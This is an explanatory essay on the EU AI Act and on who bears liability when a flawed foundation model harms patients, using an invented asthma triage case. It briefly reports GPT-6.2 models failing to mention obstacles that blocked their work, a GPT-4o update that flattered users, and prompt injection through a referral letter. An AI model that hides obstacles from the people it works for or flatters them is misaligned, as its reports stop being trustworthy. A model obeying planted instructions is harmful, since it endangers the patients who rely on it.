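# The EU AI Act's duties on deployers and the question of who pays when a foundation model is flawed

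## The question, the parties and the basic rules of liability

A foundation model, or base model, is a large AI model on which other companies build products. A handful of developers train the leading ones, and thousands of chatbots, recruitment tools and medical assistants run on them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both the models and the products. It sets safety duties for the companies involved and backs them with fines, but it gives people injured by a faulty system no right to compensation. Whether they get any money, and from whom, depends instead on product liability law, national negligence rules, equality and data protection law, and the contracts between the companies.

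Suppose a company trains a base model and sells access to it. A maker of medical software uses the model to build a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's symptoms and measurements and proposes how soon a doctor should see the patient. A hospital buys the assistant for its emergency department. A man arrives with an asthma attack that his inhaler has not relieved. The assistant rates him as fit to wait a day or two. The nurse follows the rating and sends him home, where his breathing fails and he suffers lasting brain damage. The software company's code worked as its programmers intended. The error came from the model, which tends to give too little weight to the early signs of respiratory failure.

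The case is invented, but the error has a real counterpart. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used cases written by clinicians to test a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, and 28 of those 33 concerned an asthma attack. In one answer the model identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then dismissed it. The 64 answers covered only asthma and a complication of diabetes, so they do not give a general error rate, and the service never rated a case too low in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Not every model fails this way. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in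 Urology*, six models rated 89% of cases correctly and generally recognised the emergencies. The feature of the asthma answers that matters most for liability is that the same mistake recurred in the same kind of case, as one would expect of a fault in a widely used product.

### Four parties, and what each of them can see

The company that trains the base model is the model developer, which the AI Act calls the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software company is the system provider, which sells an AI product under its own name, often built on someone else's model. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The patient is the victim, who did not choose the technology and may not know that it played a part in his treatment.

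Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits of their models but not how others will use them, while the organisations that use them know their own use but may not know the limits. The hospital can switch the assistant off or have a nurse check every rating, but it cannot open the model or retrain it. The system provider can add instructions and filters around the model and test the result. It usually reaches the model only through the developer's servers, so it cannot repair the model either, although a provider with enough skill can retrain a model that its developer has published for download. Some repairs belong with the developer in any case. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which works more reliably in the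 model itself than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it.

A flaw at the top of the chain can also reach many products on the same day. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in its workplace assistant, its coding agent and its interface for outside companies at the same time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. From 5 August 2025, a routing error at the developer Anthropic sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. It also reached customers who bought the model through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and through Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. The model itself was sound, but customers on Amazon's cloud could not see that the fault lay in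 how Anthropic ran it, and they could only wait for Anthropic's repair.

Researchers disagree about how far shared models concentrate harm on particular people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites 2022 work by Bommasani and colleagues, who found support for the idea that systems with shared pre-trained components tend to exclude the same individuals. A job applicant rejected by one such system would then probably be rejected by the next. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on a single algorithm raises this risk. Raghavan's doubt carries some weight because he helped to formalise the original worry in 2021. The dispute matters less for liability than it may seem, because even if the errors fall on different people each time, they still produce many claims with one common cause, and most of the defendants will be companies that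 played no part in creating it.

### Preventing harm and paying for it

Safety law applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for missing documentation even if nobody was harmed, and the fine goes to public funds. Liability law applies when someone is injured, and it requires the responsible party to compensate the victim. The asthma patient gains nothing from a fine on the system provider. Emergency triage is one of the Act's high-risk uses, which carry its heaviest duties. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the patient may not even learn the facts behind the fine.

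The two kinds of rule support each other. A breach of a safety duty can help a victim prove carelessness in court, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent harm that no inspector has noticed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should sit with the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on safety. If the hospital bears every loss, the developer has little financial reason to correct the model's error about asthma, and if the developer bears every loss, the hospital has less reason to train its nurses to overrule the assistant.

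### The basic rules

Fault liability is the ordinary rule in the national law of EU countries. The victim must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. The hospital would be liable under this rule if the nurse accepted the assistant's rating even though the man could hardly speak and any competent nurse would have called a doctor.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. For products, the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury. The system provider would then owe compensation for a defective triage assistant even if it had tested the assistant with great care. The revised Product Liability Directive is the EU law that governs such claims for products marketed after 9 December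 2026. It counts software as a product and also covers the makers of defective components, which are items built into or connected with a product, so the model developer is a possible defendant too.

A contract claim rests on a promise, and in general only the parties to the contract can bring it. The hospital can sue the system provider if the assistant falls short of what the provider promised in the purchase contract, and the system provider can rely on its own contract with the model developer. The patient has no contract with either company, though in some countries he has one with the hospital for his treatment. The companies can divide the loss among themselves as they like, within the limits of the law, but their agreement does not give him a claim.

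Joint liability means that several parties are liable for the same harm and the victim may demand the whole sum from any of them. If both the system provider and the model developer are liable for the brain damage, the patient can collect everything from the system provider. After paying, the system provider can seek recourse, which means claiming back the developer's share. Whether it succeeds depends on proof of what went wrong and on their contract, which may cap or exclude the claim. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the system provider bears the loss instead of the patient, which is the purpose of the rule.

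### What can be wrong with a base model

A systematic error, such as underrating asthma, is the clearest kind of flaw. But every model makes mistakes, and a single wrong answer does not prove a defect. A court would want to know how often the error recurs, how serious it is and whether comparable products avoid it.

Bias is an error whose size or direction depends on who the person is. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took the records of real emergency patients and made up to twelve versions of each, 2,280 in all, changing only sex and race. The models' urgency ratings shifted with the patient's sex, and more so in some racial groups. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex in the newer ChatGPT Health, but their sample was too small to rule out a meaningful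 one. A person may lose a job, a loan or a place in the queue because of bias without anybody being injured, and product liability law does not compensate discrimination as such.

A security hole lets an outsider turn the model against the people who rely on it. In the best-known type, prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a line planted in a referral letter could change a triage rating. Developers know of the danger, and Meta warned its investors about it in January 2026, in a filing that Allmendinger and colleagues quote. The attacker is most to blame, but the victim will probably never find him.

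An update can also make a model harmful. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A hospital that tests an assistant thoroughly in March may be using a different version in April, unless its supplier has fixed the version of the model.

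Missing documentation is a different kind of flaw, because the model itself may be as good as anyone could make it. If the developer knows that its model underrates asthma and does not tell the system provider, the provider has no reason to add a safeguard and the hospital has no reason to warn its nurses. Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason such knowledge is not shared.

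### Why it is hard to trace harm to the model

A base model reaches a patient only after someone builds a product around it and someone else types into that product, and both steps affect the answer. In tests of ChatGPT Health, the rating shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases when the case included a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Most of the shifted ratings were still medically acceptable. But suppose the hospital nurse typed in such a remark from the patient's wife and the rating dropped. This could be described as a weakness of the model, which should have ignored the remark, a weakness of the assistant, which could have filtered it out, or careless use by the nurse. All three descriptions are true, and each would make a different party the defendant.

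OpenAI's products show the same overlap. In two tests, its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. If a system provider builds on such a model without adding similar instructions, the failure has two causes, the model's tendency and the missing instructions, and either company could have prevented it.

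Even a company with every record at hand can struggle to find the cause of a fault. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The engineers could not reproduce the problems at first, and they needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug, which had passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic was both model developer and system provider, so contracts and trade secrets did not limit the engineers' access to the evidence. The asthma patient, by contrast, would face two companies and a hospital, each holding part of the record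 and each with an interest in blaming the others. Asking the assistant why it gave its rating would not help much either, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that may not reflect how it reached the answer.

Legal scholars draw different conclusions from this. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, start from the American rule on component parts. Under it a supplier is liable only if its component is itself defective, if the integration makes it defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in the integration. The rule works for a car tyre, which can still be taken off and examined. They argue that a model adapted and built into an application cannot be cleanly split back into its parts, and that courts will have to reconstruct each modification at great expense. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention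 Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more hopeful. He holds that people make identifiable choices at every stage, from the training goal to the instructions in the finished product, and that courts can trace those choices and apportion liability by them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise ties liability for each layer of a system to whoever controls it. Both approaches give a sensible answer about whose choices should count, but they help less with proof. Hilbert himself says gaps remain in determining the shares of many contributors and in finding fault inside an opaque model.

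How much this difficulty matters to the patient depends on the rule he relies on. In a strict liability claim against the system provider, he can treat the assistant as one product and need not show which layer failed. If he sues the model developer for a defective component, or anyone for carelessness, he has to show where the error arose. It can therefore be fairly simple to decide who pays the victim first, even when the technical cause remains unclear. Deciding who finally bears the loss is harder, because a company that seeks recourse from another reopens the dispute about causes, now subject to the contracts between them. Some losses may not be recoverable from anyone. Suppose the hospital discovers the asthma error in time, switches the assistant off and spends a month re-examining patients, none of whom has come to harm. Lawyers call its costs pure economic loss, meaning lost money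 that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Product liability law does not cover such losses, and if the purchase contract excludes them too, the hospital will probably have to bear the cost itself.

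## 2017 to 2020: the first plans, which put liability on the operator

The EU's work on AI began with compensation, and the safety rules that became the AI Act came later. The first step was the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws, so Parliament asked it to propose one on robots and AI and to start with civil liability. Members feared that a machine that learns from experience could cause harm nobody could trace to a human mistake, leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

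The resolution left open who should pay. It asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person best able to reduce the risk. It also listed ideas to study, including compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. The last idea, and the one people remember, was to give the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

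In one passage, Parliament came close to the later problem of base models, saying that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. But its description of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", which would probably have excluded a model that runs only on a developer's servers.

### The 2019 expert group: control and benefit

In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group on liability and new technologies, split into two halves. Stakeholders dominated the half that dealt with product liability, and it never published a report. The other half, mainly academics, wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The experts rejected electronic personhood because a self-driving car that was itself liable could pay only if somebody insured it or gave it assets. If the assets ran out, the victims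 would turn to whoever profited from the car anyway.

They then debated whether strict liability should fall on the owner or on the producer. Most accidents with autonomous cars will come from malfunctions, which the producer can prevent most cheaply, but the owner decides when, where and why the car drives. The experts settled on a new category, the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. A self-driving car can have two operators. The owner, who chooses the trips, is the frontend operator, and the company that keeps supplying maps, navigation and software updates is the backend operator. The more autonomous the car, the more the company's updates may matter compared with the owner's decision to start the engine. The experts concluded that strict liability should fall only on the operator with more control, because benefit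 is too hard to measure. Ideally the legislature would name that person in advance.

The group wanted strict liability only for technology that typically causes significant harm outside private settings, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It thought a surgical robot in a hospital was unlikely to qualify, since few people are exposed to it and patients have other protection, including contracts. The triage assistant from the asthma case probably would not have qualified either. For such systems, the group proposed requiring operators to choose, monitor and maintain the technology properly, and giving victims some help with proof.

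The experts' proposals on proof would have helped the asthma patient more than the operator rule. Producers would have to build in logging where appropriate, and if the logs were missing, the court would presume the fact they should have recorded. If several companies cooperated in supplying parts of one "commercial and technological unit", and the victim could show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which one, all of the companies would be jointly liable. It is debatable whether a base model and the product built on it form such a unit. The assistant cannot work without the model, which favors treating them as one. But the model also serves thousands of other products, and the experts wanted courts to consider how exclusive the combination was and whether the companies marketed it together. If a court accepted the unit, the patient could sue both companies without having to prove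 which layer failed.

*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 assessment, criticizes, among other things, the group's limited treatment of compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which victims depend on if the liable operator has no money.

### The Commission's questions of February 2020

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI together with a report on safety and liability. In the report, it asked for views on two ideas close to those of the experts. AI that exposes the public to dangers like those of cars, aircraft or nuclear plants might need strict liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance. For all other AI, the large majority, the Commission was considering whether to make fault and causation easier to prove. It took no position on who should be strictly liable. It also conceded that stand-alone software was hard to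 classify as a product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. This uncertainty later made Parliament's draft hard to apply to model developers.

The White Paper put more emphasis on preventing harm. It outlined duties for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, with checks before a system reached the market, and it assigned each duty to the party best placed to address the risk. Who should pay for damage remained a separate question. The White Paper also defined high-risk AI differently than the liability experts had. Its examples of risky sectors included health care, so an emergency triage tool would very likely have counted as high-risk.

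### Parliament's draft regulation

In May 2020, before the Commission had proposed legislation on the subject, Voss (2020) presented Parliament's legal affairs committee with a draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. It made only the "deployer" liable, defined as the person who decides on the use of a system, controls its risk, and benefits from its operation. The draft left the backend operator, like the manufacturer, to product liability law. Its annex listed five kinds of high-risk system: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places.

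On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a revised version, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It called the deployer the frontend operator and added the backend operator as a possible defendant. A frontend operator exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology, provides data and an essential support service, and so also has a degree of control. Control means any action that influences the system's operation and so the risk to other people, for example by determining its input or output. Parliament adopted the experts' two types of operator but not their rule that only one of them should be liable.

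Parliament's plan would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, even if they had taken due care or the system had acted autonomously. They could avoid liability only through force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as an earthquake, or by showing that the victim alone was to blame. An annex would list all high-risk systems, and the Commission would review it at least every six months. In the adopted text, however, the annex contains only an ellipsis in brackets, so Parliament never said which systems it meant.

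Both operators of a listed system would have had to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. In 2017 Parliament had opposed restricting damages for personal harm merely because a machine had caused it. Parliament justified the low caps by saying that the regulation dealt with one person harmed in one operation, whereas product liability deals with whole product lines that share a defect.

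The drafting of the caps is muddled. Voss had proposed totals for all the victims of one operation, €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. The adopted version refers to a single affected person but keeps his clause reducing everyone's share when the combined claims exceed the maximum. Under a literal reading, three people injured by the same self-driving car would have to share €2 million. Parliament's explanation of the caps also fits flaws in base models badly. Such a flaw causes harm one operation at a time, so each victim would have a separate cap, but it is also the kind of shared defect that Parliament had assigned to product liability.

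For every system not on the list, liability would depend on fault, with the burden of proof reversed. The operator would have to show either that somebody had activated the system without its knowledge, despite reasonable precautions, or that it had taken care in choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. National law would set the amount of compensation. If an outsider had tampered with the system and could not be traced or had no money, the operator would pay instead. This rule would arguably have covered a triage rating changed by hidden instructions in a referral letter.

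If there were several operators, they would be jointly liable, and one that had paid the victim in full could claim back the others' shares, based on their degrees of control. If one could not pay, the others would cover its share. The draft invalidated any agreement that cut the victim's rights, but it did not restrict contracts between companies. Parliament only asked the Commission to consider whether the EU needed rules against clauses excluding liability between businesses. A model developer with enough bargaining power could therefore still have used a contract to avoid the loss.

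### The draft applied to a base model

The asthma patient would probably have had to rely on the fault rule. Parliament distinguished high-risk systems, which endanger unknown people in a public square, from systems used on specific people who have usually agreed to it, such as in hospital surgery. Emergency triage looks more like surgery. The hospital would then have to prove that it took care, but Parliament made that fairly easy. It would presume that the hospital had chosen the assistant carefully if it had bought a certified system, and had operated it carefully if it had monitored the assistant and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. Installing every update would also count in the hospital's favour, although an update can make a model harmful. A careful hospital would probably not be liable, so the patient would have to sue someone else.

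The system provider, which maintains and updates the assistant, fits the definition of a backend operator well. The model developer is a harder case. If it runs the model on its own servers, changes it from time to time and answers every query the assistant sends, it continuously shapes the technology, provides a service the assistant cannot work without, and influences every rating. Parliament's definition does not require knowledge of the use, so the developer could be an operator without knowing that the hospital uses its model. Its lawyers would reply that "the technology" means the finished assistant, whose features the system provider defines. The broader reading seems better, since Parliament stressed that influence over the algorithms through continuous updates can outweigh the decision to use a system. A developer that publishes its model for download and offers no further support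 would fall outside the definition, even though an unsupported model is no safer than a maintained one.

A developer counted as an operator would have had trouble using the defence. A company that does not know the task cannot show that it chose a suitable system for it, and it issues updates instead of installing them. Read strictly, the fault rule would have left such a developer almost no way to avoid liability, which is close to strict liability for a system that Parliament had not listed. A court might have adapted the four requirements to developers, for instance by asking how they tested the model and what they told their customers, but the draft gave no guidance on how to do so.

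The larger obstacle is that a backend operator counted as an operator only if the 1985 Product Liability Directive did not already cover its liability. If it was a producer under that directive, the directive applied instead. The draft therefore covered model developers only where product liability law did not, and in 2020 nobody could say with confidence where that was, because it was unclear whether software was a product. A developer facing a claim under the regulation could argue that it was a producer, so that the patient would have to prove a defect. If the claim came under the directive, the developer could argue that a model reached over the internet is a service and not a product. Courts would eventually have decided the point, but at the expense of the first victims.

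In the same resolution, Parliament also undermined its own category of backend operator by asking the Commission to revise the directive so that "producer" would include developers, service providers and backend operators. If the Commission had done exactly that, hardly any backend operators would have remained for the regulation to cover. That might have been better in the case of a base model, since the developer would at least have faced one clear set of rules.

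A person who consulted a health chatbot at home could have fared worse under the draft than the hospital patient. Parliament accepted that consumers can be operators, and its definition of an affected person excluded the system's operator. Someone who followed the chatbot's bad advice about his own asthma might therefore have had no claim.

### One operator or several

The draft's other weakness was the number of possible defendants. In a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2020) had proposed making one party strictly liable, whichever was best able to control and manage the risk, so that claimants would have a single party to sue. Joint liability helps the patient only once he has established who the operators are, and it means that every company in the chain has to insure against the same accident. The companies would then argue about their degrees of control, which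 the draft gave no way to measure. The hospital can switch the assistant off and the developer can correct its error about asthma, but it is not obvious how to express either kind of control as a percentage. Another study for Parliament proposed a single liable operator again in 2025.

The Commission never proposed Parliament's regulation. When Parliament voted, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, the Commission's work programme mentioned AI legislation on security, liability, fundamental rights and data, but none of its annexes listed such an initiative. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and left liability until last. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Wendehorst finds that order surprising, given how long liability had been on the agenda. She considers the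 2020 draft much more mature than the 2017 resolution and strikingly similar to thinking inside parts of the Commission. She also describes liability as highly controversial, because it can fall under several legal frameworks, each with its own Commission departments and parliamentary committees. In 2022 the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a directive on fault claims, neither of which made operators strictly liable.

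## 2021 to 2026: what the AI Act requires of deployers and of model developers

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 treated AI much as EU law treats lifts, toys and medical devices. The maker states what its product is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose, and affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU rules. The Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with little or no risk. Software that sorts job applications counts as high-risk because of what employers do with it, whatever technology it contains.

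Base models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can draft emails and rate patients, and its developer need not decide in advance how it will be used. Under the 2021 proposal, the developer would have had duties only if it also sold a system for one of the regulated uses. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed to extend adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk tasks. Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the developers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and the developers of the most capable models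 would also have to assess and reduce risks. The deal also gave deployers, whom the 2021 proposal called "users", more duties. Parliament had pushed for the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation, which were not in that proposal.

The final Act therefore has two sets of obligations, one for models and one for systems, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as independent. A company that trains a model and builds a product on it has to meet both. If the software company behind the triage assistant uses another firm's model, the model duties stay with that firm. The software company must obtain the model's documentation and work the known limitations into its own risk management.

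### The deployer's duties, one by one

Most of the deployer's duties concern high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that uses AI in its work. It first required deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about the systems they used. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act, requires only measures that support the staff's AI literacy, and companies do not have to guarantee any particular level. The legislators thought the old wording too heavy a burden, especially for smaller firms. A hospital that offers its nurses a course on the triage assistant now probably complies even if some of them learn little from it.

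Article 26 sets out deployers' core duties for high-risk systems, beginning with the duty to follow the provider's instructions. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider has tested, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must therefore mention a weakness with asthma if the software company knows of it or could foresee it. If the warning is missing, a hospital can follow the instructions, repeat the error with every asthma patient and still comply with this duty.

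The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The software company must design the assistant so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its ratings and stop it. The hospital can largely decide how to organise this work. But if it makes every nurse who overrules a rating justify the decision to a manager, a regulator could reasonably find that it has not supported the nurses, even though they have authority on paper.

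A deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. The hospital controls what its nurses type in and which measurements reach the assistant, but not the data on which the developer trained the model. The duty therefore does not cover the training data, a likely source of the asthma error.

The hospital again follows the provider's instructions when it monitors the assistant. If it has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the software company or the distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This duty can be expensive, and the Act gives the hospital no claim for the cost of re-examining its patients.

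After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Death and serious harm to health count even if the malfunction led to them only indirectly, so the asthma patient's brain damage would qualify. But the duty begins only when the hospital has identified the incident. A patient whom the nurse sends home may collapse and arrive at a different hospital, where nobody knows that an AI system rated him.

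The hospital must keep the assistant's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the assistant runs on the software company's servers, the company probably controls the logs and must keep them for the same minimum period. Neither rule covers the model developer's own records of the queries it answers. The six-month minimum is much shorter than the ten years for which the software company must keep its technical documentation, and a patient may take more than six months to discover that software played a part in his treatment.

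An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. A deployer must also tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The hospital would have to tell the asthma patient that an AI system was helping to rate how urgent his case was. Without that information, he would be unlikely to think of suing anyone but the hospital. Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system in an EU database, and they may not use one that its provider has failed to register.

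Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a listed system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI recruitment software does not have to make the assessment. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which people the system may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, it may refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. When the hospital describes the risks, it has to take into account what the software company has told it, so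 a limitation that the model developer has not disclosed will probably be missing from this assessment as well.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This last duty matters more for a health chatbot used at home than for the triage assistant, which the nurse uses and the patient may never see.

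### How a deployer turns into a provider

These duties assume that the hospital takes the assistant as it comes. Under Article 25, a deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations, if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which then remains high-risk;
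- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check of a high-risk system against the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

A hospital could easily change a system's purpose by accident. Suppose it has a licence for a general chatbot, which its staff use for letters and summaries, and the head of the emergency department tells nurses to paste patients' symptoms into it and act on its answers. The hospital has arguably turned the chatbot into an emergency triage system, and it now owes everything that a medical software company would owe. Its lawyers could reply that the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has specified, so a customer who misuses the chatbot has not changed its purpose.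 But under that reading the rule would rarely apply, and Article 25 expressly covers deployers.

The company that sold the chatbot is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the hospital. Under the Omnibus, this cooperation includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues regard the rule as a partial answer to the need for coordination between companies in the chain. One reason it is only partial is that the duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence saying so in the terms of use is probably enough. A hospital that overlooks it has all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

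The software company that builds a triage assistant on someone else's model is in a better position. Under Article 25(4), the two companies must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the supplies this rule covers. It also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching this rule or the duty to cooperate with a new provider. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

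Much will depend on bargaining, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points out that model developers have technical knowledge, evaluation resources and negotiating power that their customers typically cannot match. Under the Act, whether a developer has given enough help is measured against the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the large developers do much to define. The Act also does not require the agreement to include a clause on who pays for damage.

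The written agreement rule fits poorly with models that anyone can download. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are openly licensed. Such a developer cannot know which of the people who downloaded its model are building a triage assistant.

### What the model developer owes

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and supply information to companies that want to build AI systems on the model. That information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations.

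An annex to the Act lists the minimum content of the documentation for system providers, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. Error rates and test results are not on the list. Evaluation results belong in the documentation for the authorities, which system providers have no right to see under Article 53. A developer that knows its model underrates asthma could therefore supply every listed item without mentioning the problem. The general requirement to explain limitations should oblige the developer to say more, although the same provision protects its trade secrets.

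Developers can use the voluntary code of practice of 10 July 2025 to show compliance. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, the code encourages them to record known limitations but largely keeps to the Act's own lists of what they must pass on. The system provider is still legally responsible for the conformity assessment. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information does not have to supply the documentation at all, unless the model is one of the most capable.

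The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can designate other models, taking into account, for example, whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to:

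- evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties would probably not have caught the asthma error. The code of practice names four risks that its signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tendency to underrate one kind of emergency looks more like an ordinary quality problem. Article 15 regulates the quality of high-risk systems, so the software company must make the triage assistant appropriately accurate and robust, and must guard against attacks that exploit flaws in the model inside it. Neither Article 53 nor Article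 55 requires the developer to make the model itself accurate.

The developer may not hear of the injury. The hospital reports it to the software company and the authorities. If the software company then corrects the assistant, Article 20 requires it to inform distributors and deployers, but not its own suppliers. A developer with reporting duties therefore depends on its customers or the authorities to tell it about incidents, unless the written agreement requires the software company to do so.

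### When retraining makes a company the provider of a model

Many software companies retrain a model on their own data before building a product on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reads the Act as implying that a company that puts a modified model on the market may become its provider. It also finds the definitions too vague to show reliably where a model ends and a system begins, or who bears which duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

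For example, if the developer trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the software company used 10<sup>21</sup> to retrain it on hospital records, the retraining would take one thirty-thousandth of the original computation, or about one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

Companies can measure the computation used in retraining, but it is a poor guide to harm. A short round of retraining on badly chosen records can make a model worse at recognising when a patient's breathing is failing. Nobody then has a duty under Article 53 to document the retrained model, because the developer documented only the original and the software company does not count as a model provider. The software company is still responsible for the triage assistant as a whole, so the gap is more in information than in responsibility. A company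 whose retraining exceeds the computation threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data.

### How far the Act is "deployer-focused"
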